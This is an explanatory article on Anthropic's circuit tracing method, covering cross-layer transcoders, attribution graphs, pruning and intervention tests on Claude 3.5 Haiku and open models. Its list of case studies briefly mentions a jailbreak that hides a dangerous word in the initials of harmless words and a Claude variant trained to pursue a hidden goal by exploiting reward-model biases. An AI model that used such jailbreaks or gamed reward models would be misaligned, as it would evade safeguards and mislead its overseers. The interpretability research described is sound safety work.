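# Circuit tracing with attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on open models

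## What did Anthropic trace in 2025, and in which models?

Circuit tracing is a technique for finding the internal steps a language model takes between receiving a prompt and producing the next word of its answer. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced it on 27 March 2025 in two papers by largely the same team. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. The technique produces a diagram called an attribution graph. Its nodes are pieces of the model's internal activity on one prompt, and its arrows show how strongly each piece influenced the others.

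The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The field exists because developers specify how a model learns but have little control over what it learns. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Researchers have to examine the model's internals because the output alone doesn't show whether the model went through an intermediate step that represents Texas or recalled the ending of a similar sentence from its training data.

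### From a prompt to the next token

Claude 3.5 Haiku, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or special characters. Haiku has separate tokens for capitalisation and for a line break. The model converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The logits determine how likely each token is to come next. One run from prompt to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write a longer text, the model adds the new token to the prompt and runs another forward pass.

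Each level of the stack pairs an attention layer with an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. For every position, an attention layer computes a set of weights, called the attention pattern, over that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from them in proportion to the weights. MLP layers process each position separately. They consist of neurons, which each take a weighted sum of their inputs, apply a nonlinear function and pass on the result. In the Dallas prompt, the model produces its answer at the last token, "is", so any information from "Dallas" has to reach that position through attention. The MLP layers along the way process this information.

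Both kinds of layer take the current vector at a position as input and add their output to it, rather than overwriting it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that it can always be split back into the outputs of all the layers so far. Circuit tracing depends on this property, which lets researchers measure how much of a late layer's input came from any given earlier layer.

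### Neurons, features and transcoders

Neurons make poor units for that accounting because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to many seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. A reader would learn very little from a list of the neurons active on the Dallas prompt, since each one also helps represent other things.

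Interpretability researchers therefore work with features, which are learned units that are active on few inputs and often represent a concept a person can name, such as a particular word, a sentiment or a step in a line of reasoning. An auxiliary network learns the features from the model's activity, and people label them, mostly by reading text on which each feature is active. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, that seems to respond to Polish surnames. Its strongest input tokens include "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Many features have less clear meanings. One that Ameisen and colleagues kept in a graph about Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to the player's name. Lindsey and colleagues concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

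Sparse autoencoders made features available in large numbers. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rebuilds a model's activity at one point from a few active features, drawn from a very large stock. Anthropic's researchers first tried it on a single-layer transformer. Eight months later, in May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that they had found interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model that the software developer Simon Willison (2024) placed midway between the inexpensive Haiku and the top model, Opus. But a sparse autoencoder describes only the activity at one point, not how the model computed it. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues explain that a test on one prompt may show that a Polish-surname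 feature switches on some later feature, without showing whether an English-surname feature would do the same on another prompt. To address this, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that learn to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input, again using sparsely active features. Other groups, including Templeton's, had proposed the idea but not explored it.

When a transcoder replaces the MLP layer, the direct link between two features at the same token position has the same strength on every prompt. Its effect on a given prompt then depends only on how active the earlier feature is. Dunefsky and colleagues tested transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on the 410-million-parameter model, they judged 41 of 50 randomly chosen transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. The samples are too small to rank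 the two tools, but they show no sign that the easier circuit analysis comes with less interpretable features.

### The two papers

*Circuit Tracing* scales this approach up. Ameisen and colleagues credit Dunefsky's group with the core logic of their graphs but use a different kind of transcoder. In their cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They substitute these features for the model's MLP layers to get a more interpretable "replacement model", and they draw each attribution graph from a version of it fitted to a particular prompt. The replacement model may compute its results differently from the original, so a graph is only a hypothesis about the original. They test it with interventions, in which they suppress, amplify or insert features in the original model and measure what changes.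 Much of the paper measures how well the method works and describes where it fails. The paper explains the method with three small examples: completing an acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", naming the sport that Michael Jordan plays, and adding 36 and 59.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* mostly applies circuit tracing. Its title reflects an analogy with evolution. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that simple training algorithms produce intricate mechanisms, just as evolution's simple principles have produced intricate organisms. They compare features to cells, the graphs to a wiring diagram of the brain, and their method to a microscope. Simpler tools can test a hypothesis that a researcher already has, but they expect that finding the hypothesis will often be harder, especially as models become more capable. So they wanted an instrument that assumes little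 in advance and can reveal mechanisms nobody had guessed.

### The models

The smaller of the two main models is 18L, an 18-layer research model that Anthropic trained only on pretraining data. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Ameisen and colleagues developed the method on 18L, and their acronym and Michael Jordan graphs come from that model.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, was the company's "lightweight production model" when the papers appeared. After pretraining, it went through finetuning, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and declines some of them. Researchers can therefore use it to study behaviour such as refusals, which finetuning instils and which a model with only pretraining rarely shows. The auxiliary networks also differ in size. A transcoder's dictionary is the full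 set of features it has learned for one model, and the largest dictionary for 18L has 10 million features, compared with 30 million for Haiku.

Both papers include results from more than one model. For the addition example in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues show Haiku's graph because the patterns are clearer there, and they report the same structure in 18L. One study in the *Biology* paper examines a variant of Claude that another team, Marks and colleagues, had trained to pursue a hidden goal. This variant needed a separate dictionary of 10 million features.

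### The case studies

The *Biology* paper has ten investigations:

- Multi-step reasoning: the Dallas prompt, and whether the model represents Texas on the way to Austin.
- Planning in poems: how the model writes the second line of a rhyming couplet, and at what point it settles on the rhyme word.
- Multilingual circuits: what happens inside the model when the same request, for the opposite of "small", comes in English, French and Chinese.
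- Addition: the sum 36+59 again, followed by a search for other contexts in which the same features are active, among them tables of astronomical measurements and academic citations.
- Medical diagnosis: a short description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, where the model has to suggest one further symptom to ask about.
- Entity recognition and hallucination: what separates a question about Michael Jordan, which the model answers, from the same question about an unknown "Michael Batkin", which it declines.
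- Refusals: how the model comes to turn down a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia, a mixture that gives off toxic gas.
- A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse; this one hides a dangerous word in the initials of harmless ones.
- Chain-of-thought faithfulness: whether the working that the model writes out for a maths problem matches the computation inside it.
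- Hidden goals: how the specially trained variant of Claude comes to act on biases in reward models, the auxiliary models that score a language model's answers during training.

Anthropic's counts differ slightly. Ameisen and colleagues mention nine case studies in the companion paper, while *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the plain-language announcement of both papers, refers to ten behaviours.

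### Success cases and existence proofs

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. They call the selection "undoubtedly a biased sample", shaped by what their tools can show. Part of the bias arises because attribution graphs take the model's attention patterns as given and do not explain them, so Ameisen and colleagues concentrated on cases in which attention is not decisive. Anthropic also said that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words, which partly explains why there are only ten studies.

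Lindsey and colleagues therefore present the cases as existence proofs, evidence that a specific mechanism operates in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but say they cannot guarantee it. A successful case study can show that Haiku produced a particular answer partly through a particular mechanism, but not how often the model uses that mechanism. They also say that even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

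The researchers report that they tried to run intervention experiments only after choosing which cases to pursue, and that they fixed the labels and groupings of features before measuring any effects. They therefore selected cases mainly for readable, interesting graphs, which is less worrying than selecting them for successful interventions. The experiments could still have contradicted the graphs, and the paper reports that some gave unexpected results.

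### Open tools

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these experiments on Haiku, because its weights are not public. Lindsey and colleagues listed as open questions how the mechanisms appear in other models and how universal they are. On 29 May 2025, Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* a free software library and an interface on the website Neuronpedia for drawing attribution graphs and running interventions on models whose weights anyone can download. The first examples used Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), which describes the library, reports tests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Researchers have also revisited individual findings with other methods. For example, *What’s the plan?* (2026) compares planning across several language models and discusses circuits that parallel those in Haiku.

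For each of the ten studies, we can now ask whether anyone has found the same mechanism in a model that outsiders can inspect. If nobody has, we can ask whether the open models lack it, the available tools miss it, or no one has looked yet.

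## How does the method turn a prompt into a graph?

To draw attribution graphs, researchers first train a transcoder that covers the whole model, which they do only once. For any prompt, they then run the model, rewrite its computation in terms of the transcoder's features, calculate how strongly each feature influenced the others, and discard whatever had little influence on the output. Finally, they label and group the remaining features and test the resulting explanation on the original model.

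### Training the cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has a set of features for every MLP layer of the model. Each feature has one encoder vector, which determines how active the feature is, and several decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the MLP outputs. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$, at one token position. Ameisen and colleagues compute the activations of that layer's features as

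$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right)$$

The matrix $W_{enc}^{\ell}$ contains the encoder vectors of all the features at layer $\ell$. Multiplying the residual stream by this matrix gives each feature's preactivation, which is the dot product of its encoder vector with the stream. The preactivation is large when the stream points strongly in the direction the feature responds to. JumpReLU leaves a preactivation unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Nearly all features fall below their threshold on any given token. Even with the largest dictionaries, an average of only 88 features are active per token in 18L and 235 in Haiku.

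The active features then produce an estimate $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ of what the model's own MLP at layer $\ell$ puts out:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The sum includes layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers. A feature at layer 3, for example, has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output at each layer from 3 to the last. The estimate of the MLP output at layer 10 therefore adds contributions from features at layers 1 to 10.

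Training adjusts the encoders and decoders of all layers together and leaves the language model alone. It minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the true MLP output $y^{\ell}$, added up over the layers:

$$L_{MSE} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2$$

On its own, this loss would favour a transcoder that uses as many features as it can on every token, and nobody could read the result. A sparsity penalty works against that:

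$$L_{sparsity} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left( c \cdot \| W_{dec,i}^{\ell} \| \cdot a_i^{\ell} \right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|$ is the length of all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors concatenated, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a fairly active one, and the penalty comes close to a count of the active features. The constant $c$ controls how soon tanh levels off. Dunefsky and colleagues had used a simpler penalty, the sum of the activations, which keeps growing as a feature becomes more active. The formula includes the decoder length because training could otherwise lower the penalty without switching any features off, by shrinking a feature's activation and lengthening its decoder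 vectors to compensate.

Ameisen and colleagues found this combination modestly better than the alternatives but suspect that other choices would do about as well. They also point out that neither loss rewards their ultimate goal, a readable circuit that works the way the model does. Training rewards only accurate outputs from few features, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the circuit meets that goal.

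### Per-layer transcoders

The alternative is a per-layer transcoder (PLT), the kind that Dunefsky and colleagues trained. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use PLTs to study Alibaba's open Qwen-3 models and define them by two equations:

$$z = f\left(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \tilde{h}' = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}$$

The vector $h$ is the input to one MLP, $z$ holds the feature activations, and $\tilde{h}'$ estimates that MLP's output. The terms $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are learned constants, and $f$ is JumpReLU or a similar function. Each feature has one decoder vector and affects later layers only through what it adds to its own layer's output.

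The choice between a CLT and PLTs visibly changes the graph when many layers repeat one operation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark". With PLTs, the graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a CLT, the whole path collapses into features at layer 1. Such chains probably arise because the residual stream grows in norm from layer to layer in many models, so older information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. A single CLT feature can do all the amplifying because it writes to every later layer. In a comparison of two 10-million-feature dictionaries for 18L, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with PLTs.

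Shorter paths are easier to read and have fewer places where a missing feature can interrupt them, but they can omit steps that the original model performs. In the PLT graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this, which is an omission if the original model works through the same exchange. CLTs also need more decoder parameters for the same number of features, by a factor of about half the number of layers, although Ameisen and colleagues found them at least as good as PLTs for the same training compute. The steps that follow are the same for both.

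### From replacement model to local replacement model

To run the replacement model, researchers compute each layer's feature activations from the residual stream and overwrite the MLP's output with the CLT's estimate. The attention layers run as usual.

The replacement model is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer. Each estimate is slightly wrong, so the CLT computes the next layer's features from a slightly wrong input, and the errors build up. The CLT was also trained on the original model's activity, which differs from the activity it receives in the replacement model. Even with its largest dictionary, the replacement model for 18L predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

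For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its internal values. They keep the features in place of the MLPs, but fix the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their recorded values. The model divides by these denominators to keep its vectors at a standard size. Finally, at every layer and token position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's estimate.

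After these adjustments, the local replacement model reproduces every logit of the original exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because even a useless transcoder would produce it, with larger correction terms. The match also holds only for this prompt and only while the model is undisturbed. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a complicated function at one point and drifts away from it further out. They measure mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which the replacement computes its results in the same way as the original, by how far the two models diverge after a disturbance.

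### Why the influences become linear

The method fixes attention and normalization so that the influences of features add up. In a transformer they ordinarily don't, because when two earlier features feed into a nonlinear function, the effect of one depends on the other, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them. The original model has nonlinear functions in its MLP neurons, attention patterns and normalization.

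Transcoder features bypass the neurons. For attention, Dunefsky and colleagues write the output of one attention head (each attention layer has several, working in parallel) at token $t$ as

$$\sum_{s} \text{score}(t, s)\; W_{OV}\, x_s$$

where $s$ runs over token $t$ and the tokens before it. The matrix $W_{OV}$ is part of the model's weights and is the same for every prompt. It determines what information the head takes from a token. The scores make up the attention pattern, and they depend on the vectors $x$ in a complicated way. Once the researchers hold the scores at their recorded values, the head's output is a plain weighted sum. Doubling a feature's contribution at "Dallas" doubles what arrives from it at "is". Normalization works similarly: the model divides each vector by a number that it calculates from the vector itself, and if that number stays fixed, the division is just a multiplication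 by a constant.

The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, so a feature's preactivation, its value before the threshold is applied, is a linear function of the activations of earlier features. Hanna and Ameisen stress that the direct effects calculated this way are exact, given the fixed attention patterns and denominators. A method that approximates a nonlinear function by its slope would only give estimates.

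Ameisen and colleagues name three places where the complexity may have gone. Some of it becomes multi-step paths in the graph, which researchers can inspect. Some of it is hidden in the fixed attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain. The CLT may also have removed some of it by learning a shortcut that usually gives the right output but that the original model doesn't use. A shortcut is more dangerous than an unexplained attention pattern, which is a known gap, because it would look like any other part of the graph.

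### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model on one prompt. It has four types of node:

- Output nodes represent candidates for the next token. The method takes the most probable tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the cases that Ameisen and colleagues studied, fewer than three were enough.
- Feature nodes represent a feature that is active at a particular token position. A feature that is active at two positions has two nodes.
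- Embedding nodes represent the tokens of the prompt, in the form of the vectors with which the model starts.
- Error nodes represent the part of each MLP output that the features failed to reconstruct. They influence other nodes but have no incoming edges, because the method has no account of where they come from.

An edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

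where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is a "virtual weight", the amount by which the target's preactivation rises for each unit of source activation. It is virtual because the number is not stored anywhere in the model. It follows from the source's decoder vectors, the target's encoder vector and whatever lies between them:

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell}\; W_{enc,t}$$

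The sum covers the layers the source writes to before the target reads, from the source's layer $\ell_s$ to the layer before the target's layer $\ell_t$. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ describes how a vector added to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and the source's token position changes the residual stream where the target reads it. It adds up every route that avoids the MLPs. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies it by $W_{OV}$ and the fixed attention score. If the source and target are at the same token position and no attention head is involved, the weight reduces to a dot product of decoder and encoder vectors, which is the fixed link between features that Dunefsky and colleagues used.

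With PLTs, the source writes to only one layer, so there is no sum over layers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to Google's open model Gemma-3-4b-it, uses this product of one decoder vector, the fixed matrix and one encoder vector. For embedding nodes, the token's vector replaces the activation and decoder, and for error nodes, the error vector replaces them.

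The method calculates all the edges into one target at once, because calculating each edge separately would take far too long. It places the target's encoder vector at the point where the target reads the residual stream, and sends it backwards through the model by the same procedure that computes gradients in training. At each earlier point, the result shows how much any vector there would contribute to the target. Each target needs one backward pass, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. To reduce it further, researchers can begin at the output nodes and work back from only the most influential features. Hanna and Ameisen stop at 7,500 feature nodes, and report that a graph takes from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for the one with 14 billion parameters.

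Because all the influences are linear, a feature's preactivation $h_t$ is the sum of its incoming edges:

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

The sum includes the error nodes. If the transcoder's encoder has a learned constant, as in the PLTs above, that constant is added to the sum.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a target feature has three incoming edges. Source P has an activation of 3.0 and a virtual weight of 0.4, so its edge is 3.0 × 0.4 = 1.2. Source Q has an activation of 2.0 and a virtual weight of 0.5, so its edge is 1.0. The third edge, from an error node, is −0.2. The target's preactivation is the sum of these edges, 1.2 + 1.0 − 0.2 = 2.0. If the feature's threshold is below 2.0, its activation is also 2.0. The three edges account for all of this activation, but the error node's contribution is unexplained.

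### Total influence and pruning

An edge measures only direct influence. A feature may also affect the output through other features, and a researcher who wants to know which nodes matter has to count those indirect paths too. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so counting them takes matrix algebra.

Ameisen and colleagues first drop the signs of all the edges and then rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. In the invented example, the absolute values are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.2, with a total of 2.4. P therefore supplies 0.50 of the target's input, Q about 0.42 and the error node about 0.08. Let $A$ now be the matrix of these rescaled edges, with a row for each target and a column for each source. Multiplying $A$ by itself gives the strength of all the two-step paths, since the strength of a path is the product of its edges. $A^3$ gives the three-step paths, and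 so on. The matrix of total influence adds them all up:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

$I$ is the identity matrix. The second form lets a computer find the answer in one operation, without listing any paths. The series always ends because edges only run forwards, so no path can be longer than the graph.

Now suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from the target feature and the other 0.4 directly from P. P has a direct influence of 0.4, plus 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 through the target, for a total of 0.7, which is more than the target's 0.6. Q reaches the output only through the target and has an influence of 0.25, and the error node has 0.05. The four numbers add up to 1.6 rather than 1 because influence that passes through the target counts both for the target and for the node it came from. If a graph has several output nodes, the method weights them by their probabilities.

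By default, pruning ranks the nodes by these influence totals and keeps the smallest number of top nodes that together hold 80% of the summed influence. In the example, P and the target hold 1.3 out of 1.6, or 81%, so pruning would remove Q and the error node. The rule is harsh on such a small graph, because Q supplied over 40% of the target's input. Pruning then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its rescaled strength by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the top edges that make up 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues say that they set both thresholds by hand and that the choice is arbitrary. Hanna and Ameisen use the same values for Qwen-3.

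*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* describes a simpler rule, which removes every edge whose strength falls below a small cutoff. This rule can keep a strong edge into a feature that has almost no effect on the answer, whereas pruning by influence would discard that edge. But the influence calculation drops the signs, so a feature that opposes the model's answer can rank as high as one that supports it, and two opposing paths add up when they should cancel. Researchers have to check the signed edges to see whether a feature supports or opposes the answer.

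Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. On the prompt "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", where the correct continuation is "SG", Ameisen and colleagues got 236 nodes when they kept 95% of the influence, 55 at the default of 80% and 27 at 70%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so a person has to do much of the remaining work.

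### Supernodes and the "DAG" prompt

Ameisen and colleagues explain the method using an acronym that 18L cannot have memorised. The prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The model completes it with "DAG" in one step, because "dag" is a single token and a separate token earlier in the prompt has already switched on capital letters. The model gives "dag" a probability of 99.2%.

The researchers begin by labelling the features. Many features in early layers respond to a particular word and are easy to label. Late layers have many output features, which promote a particular next token. One of them is active just before the letters "dag" and raises that token's probability more than any other's, so the researchers label it "say DAG". The texts that activate it most strongly have little to do with acronyms, and Ameisen and colleagues' examples include the Dutch surname "Mesdag" and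 "Aquadag", a coating for television tubes. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the researchers may need to look at their neighbours in the graph to label them.

Three features are active on the word "Digital", each for different spellings and contexts of the word. Only the first letter matters here, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode, "Digital". They merge other features in the same way until the graph is small enough to draw. The graph then shows three main paths, from "Digital" to "say D_", from "Analytics" to "say _A" and from "Group" to "say _G", where the underscore stands for any letter. These lead to "say DA_" and "say DAG", and finally to the output. Other features indicate that the text is in the middle of an acronym that begins with N.

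The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly through the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed. The simplified diagram leaves out an error node that is the third-largest input to one of the "say DA_" features, at 0.071, after a "Digital" feature at 0.098 and an "Analytics" feature at 0.083.

Grouping features into supernodes takes a good deal of judgement, and two careful researchers could probably have drawn somewhat different versions of the published graphs from the same data. Ameisen and colleagues group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They generally want the members to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. They calculate the strength of an edge between two supernodes by averaging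 over the features in the receiving one, giving more weight to those that draw more of their input from outside the group. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) later proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

### Testing a graph with constrained patching

Researchers test a graph's predictions by intervening on the original model. Interventions are simple with a PLT because each feature writes to only one layer. Hanna and Ameisen multiply the change in a feature's activation by its decoder vector and add the result to that layer's MLP output.

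A CLT feature writes to many layers, so adding its decoder vectors at all of them as the model runs could count the same effect twice. Suppose the feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the activity at layer 2 helps cause the activity at layer 3. Adding the decoder vector at layer 2 will then also change layer 3, and adding another at layer 3 will add to that change.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They run the model normally and record the output of every MLP. Then they run it again and, within a chosen range of layers, replace each MLP's output with the recorded output plus the change in what the feature writes there. After the last layer of the range, the MLPs run freely and can respond to the change. The attention patterns stay fixed throughout. They also describe iterative patching, which recalculates the features within the range after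 each change. It captures more of the consequences, but errors cascade because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features.

In the acronym example, the researchers reversed the activations of the "Group" supernode. The probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and 18L produced other acronyms containing "DA", such as "DAM" and "DAN". Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_" supernode, as the graph predicts.

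Such a result is stronger evidence for the graph when the effect is indirect. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating feature B, B activating C, and C promoting some token. If researchers suppress A, B will almost inevitably weaken, because the experiment uses the same decoder vectors, encoder vectors and fixed attention patterns from which they calculated the edge from A to B. If the intervention's range of layers ends where B reads, B is certain to weaken. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that they get this effect "for free". The real test is whether C and the token also respond, because that requires the original model's own MLPs to pass on the change as the graph shows.

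By this standard, the acronym results are mixed. "Group" influences the output through "say _G" and "say DAG", but it also has a direct edge to the output, as do the other word supernodes. "Digital" is connected to "say DA_" both directly and through "say D_". Some of the measured drop was therefore bound to happen, and the headline figures alone don't show how much.

The effect also depends on the range of layers. The "Analytics" features act mostly through supernodes in layer 13 and above. If the range includes those layers, the supernodes there cannot respond, because the experiment holds the MLP outputs fixed. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range approached the top. For each supernode, they report the range that suppressed the output most. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it makes the published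 effects look stronger than they would with a range chosen in advance.

The researchers also describe the size of the change as a "somewhat ad-hoc" choice. Setting a feature to zero often does too little to change the model's answer, so they push it to a negative multiple of its original activation. A multiple of −1 reverses the feature's contribution. "Say _A" contains a single feature, compared with six in "say D_". Reversing that feature barely affected the output, and the effect appeared only at −5. To insert a feature that was not active on a prompt, the researchers often have to set it well above its usual activation.

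Their explanation is that an experiment captures only part of a mechanism even when the graph is right. The supernode may omit some of the features that share a role, the error nodes may carry some of the signal, and constrained patching cannot measure a feature's entire effect. This is plausible and fits the finding that similar features turn up in groups. But it weakens the conclusion, because a result at −5 shows that the model's answer is sensitive to that direction, not that the answer would have been different if the feature had merely been absent.

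### Weights that hold on every prompt

An attribution graph applies to one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also wanted to know how features are connected in general, and part of each edge offers a way to find out. For influence through the residual stream alone, the virtual weight doesn't depend on the prompt. For a CLT it is

$$V_{st} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{enc,t} \Big\rangle$$

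which is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the decoder vectors that the source writes before the target reads. Researchers can calculate it for any pair of features without running the model at all. They call the result global weights.

Many of these weights are meaningless. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors inevitably overlap, and almost every feature has some connection to every other. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. One feature they describe clearly promotes the number 15 but also raises the scores of "gag", "duty" and "temper". These errors do little harm, because "duty" is hardly ever a plausible next word where a number belongs. Similarly, a large weight between two features has no effect if they are never active together. In a sample of features from 18L, checked on about 150 million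 tokens, a significant share of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active at the same time.

One remedy is to look only at features that are active on a narrow set of prompts, such as two-digit additions. The other is to correct each weight for how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues do this with a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For a source $i$ and a target $j$, it is

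$$V_{ij}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the average activation of the source, counting each token in proportion to how active the target is there. If the two features are never active together, it is zero and the connection disappears. A simpler version counts every token on which the target is active equally. The researchers prefer to weight by activation because features often respond weakly to unrelated things.

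They tried the correction on a feature in 18L that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest raw weights connected it to features with no apparent relation to games. After the correction, many more of the top connections made sense, and the best of the earlier connections, including one to a feature for ultimate frisbee, remained.

TWERA also ranks some connections with tiny raw weights among the strongest only because the two features are often active together, so it partly reflects which topics occur together in text. It ignores influence through attention and handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably keeps another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so TWERA removes a connection that may be important.

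## What can researchers outside Anthropic run and check?

Researchers outside Anthropic can carry out every step of this method on an open model, from training the transcoder to intervening on the features in a finished graph. They can't carry out any of these steps on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they can read the graphs that Anthropic chose to publish, and until February 2026 they could also pay to query the model.

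### The circuit-tracer library

The main open tool is circuit-tracer, a library that Anthropic released in May 2025. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it as part of Anthropic's Fellows research programme. The library needs only a model, a set of transcoders and a single prompt. Earlier open tools also needed a dataset of similar prompts and a measure of success. According to *Circuit-Tracer*, no work with those tools went beyond models of 2 billion parameters, compared with 14 billion for the new library.

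The main obstacle was memory, because a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. Circuit-tracer leaves the decoder vectors on disk and loads them onto the graphics processor (GPU) only when they are needed, so the replacement model uses about as much GPU memory as the original. Gemma 2 2B runs on the free 15-gigabyte GPUs in Google's notebook service, Colab. For larger models, the developers recommend up to 40 gigabytes.

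By default, the library traces the most probable next tokens, as Ameisen and colleagues do, but users can trace other quantities, such as the difference between the scores of two tokens. A graph for "Austin" minus "Dallas" would show why a model gives one city a higher score than the other, and a feature that raises both scores equally would cancel out.

Comparing intervention results with those on Haiku requires some care because circuit-tracer uses iterative patching by default, whereas Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching, which the library offers as an option. The two methods allow different effects of a change to propagate through the model, so multiplying a feature by −2 under one method is not equivalent to multiplying it by −2 under the other.

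The first release worked with per-layer transcoders (PLTs). Version 0.2 added cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) in August 2025 (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Outside researchers could then draw graphs with the same type of dictionary that Anthropic had used for Haiku.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, wrote a second attribution library, Attribute, which also supports CLTs. *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the interpretability company Goodfire built a third for internal use. Separate implementations are useful because a programming error in one library could produce a convincing but false graph, and independent code is unlikely to contain the same error.

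### Drawing graphs on Neuronpedia

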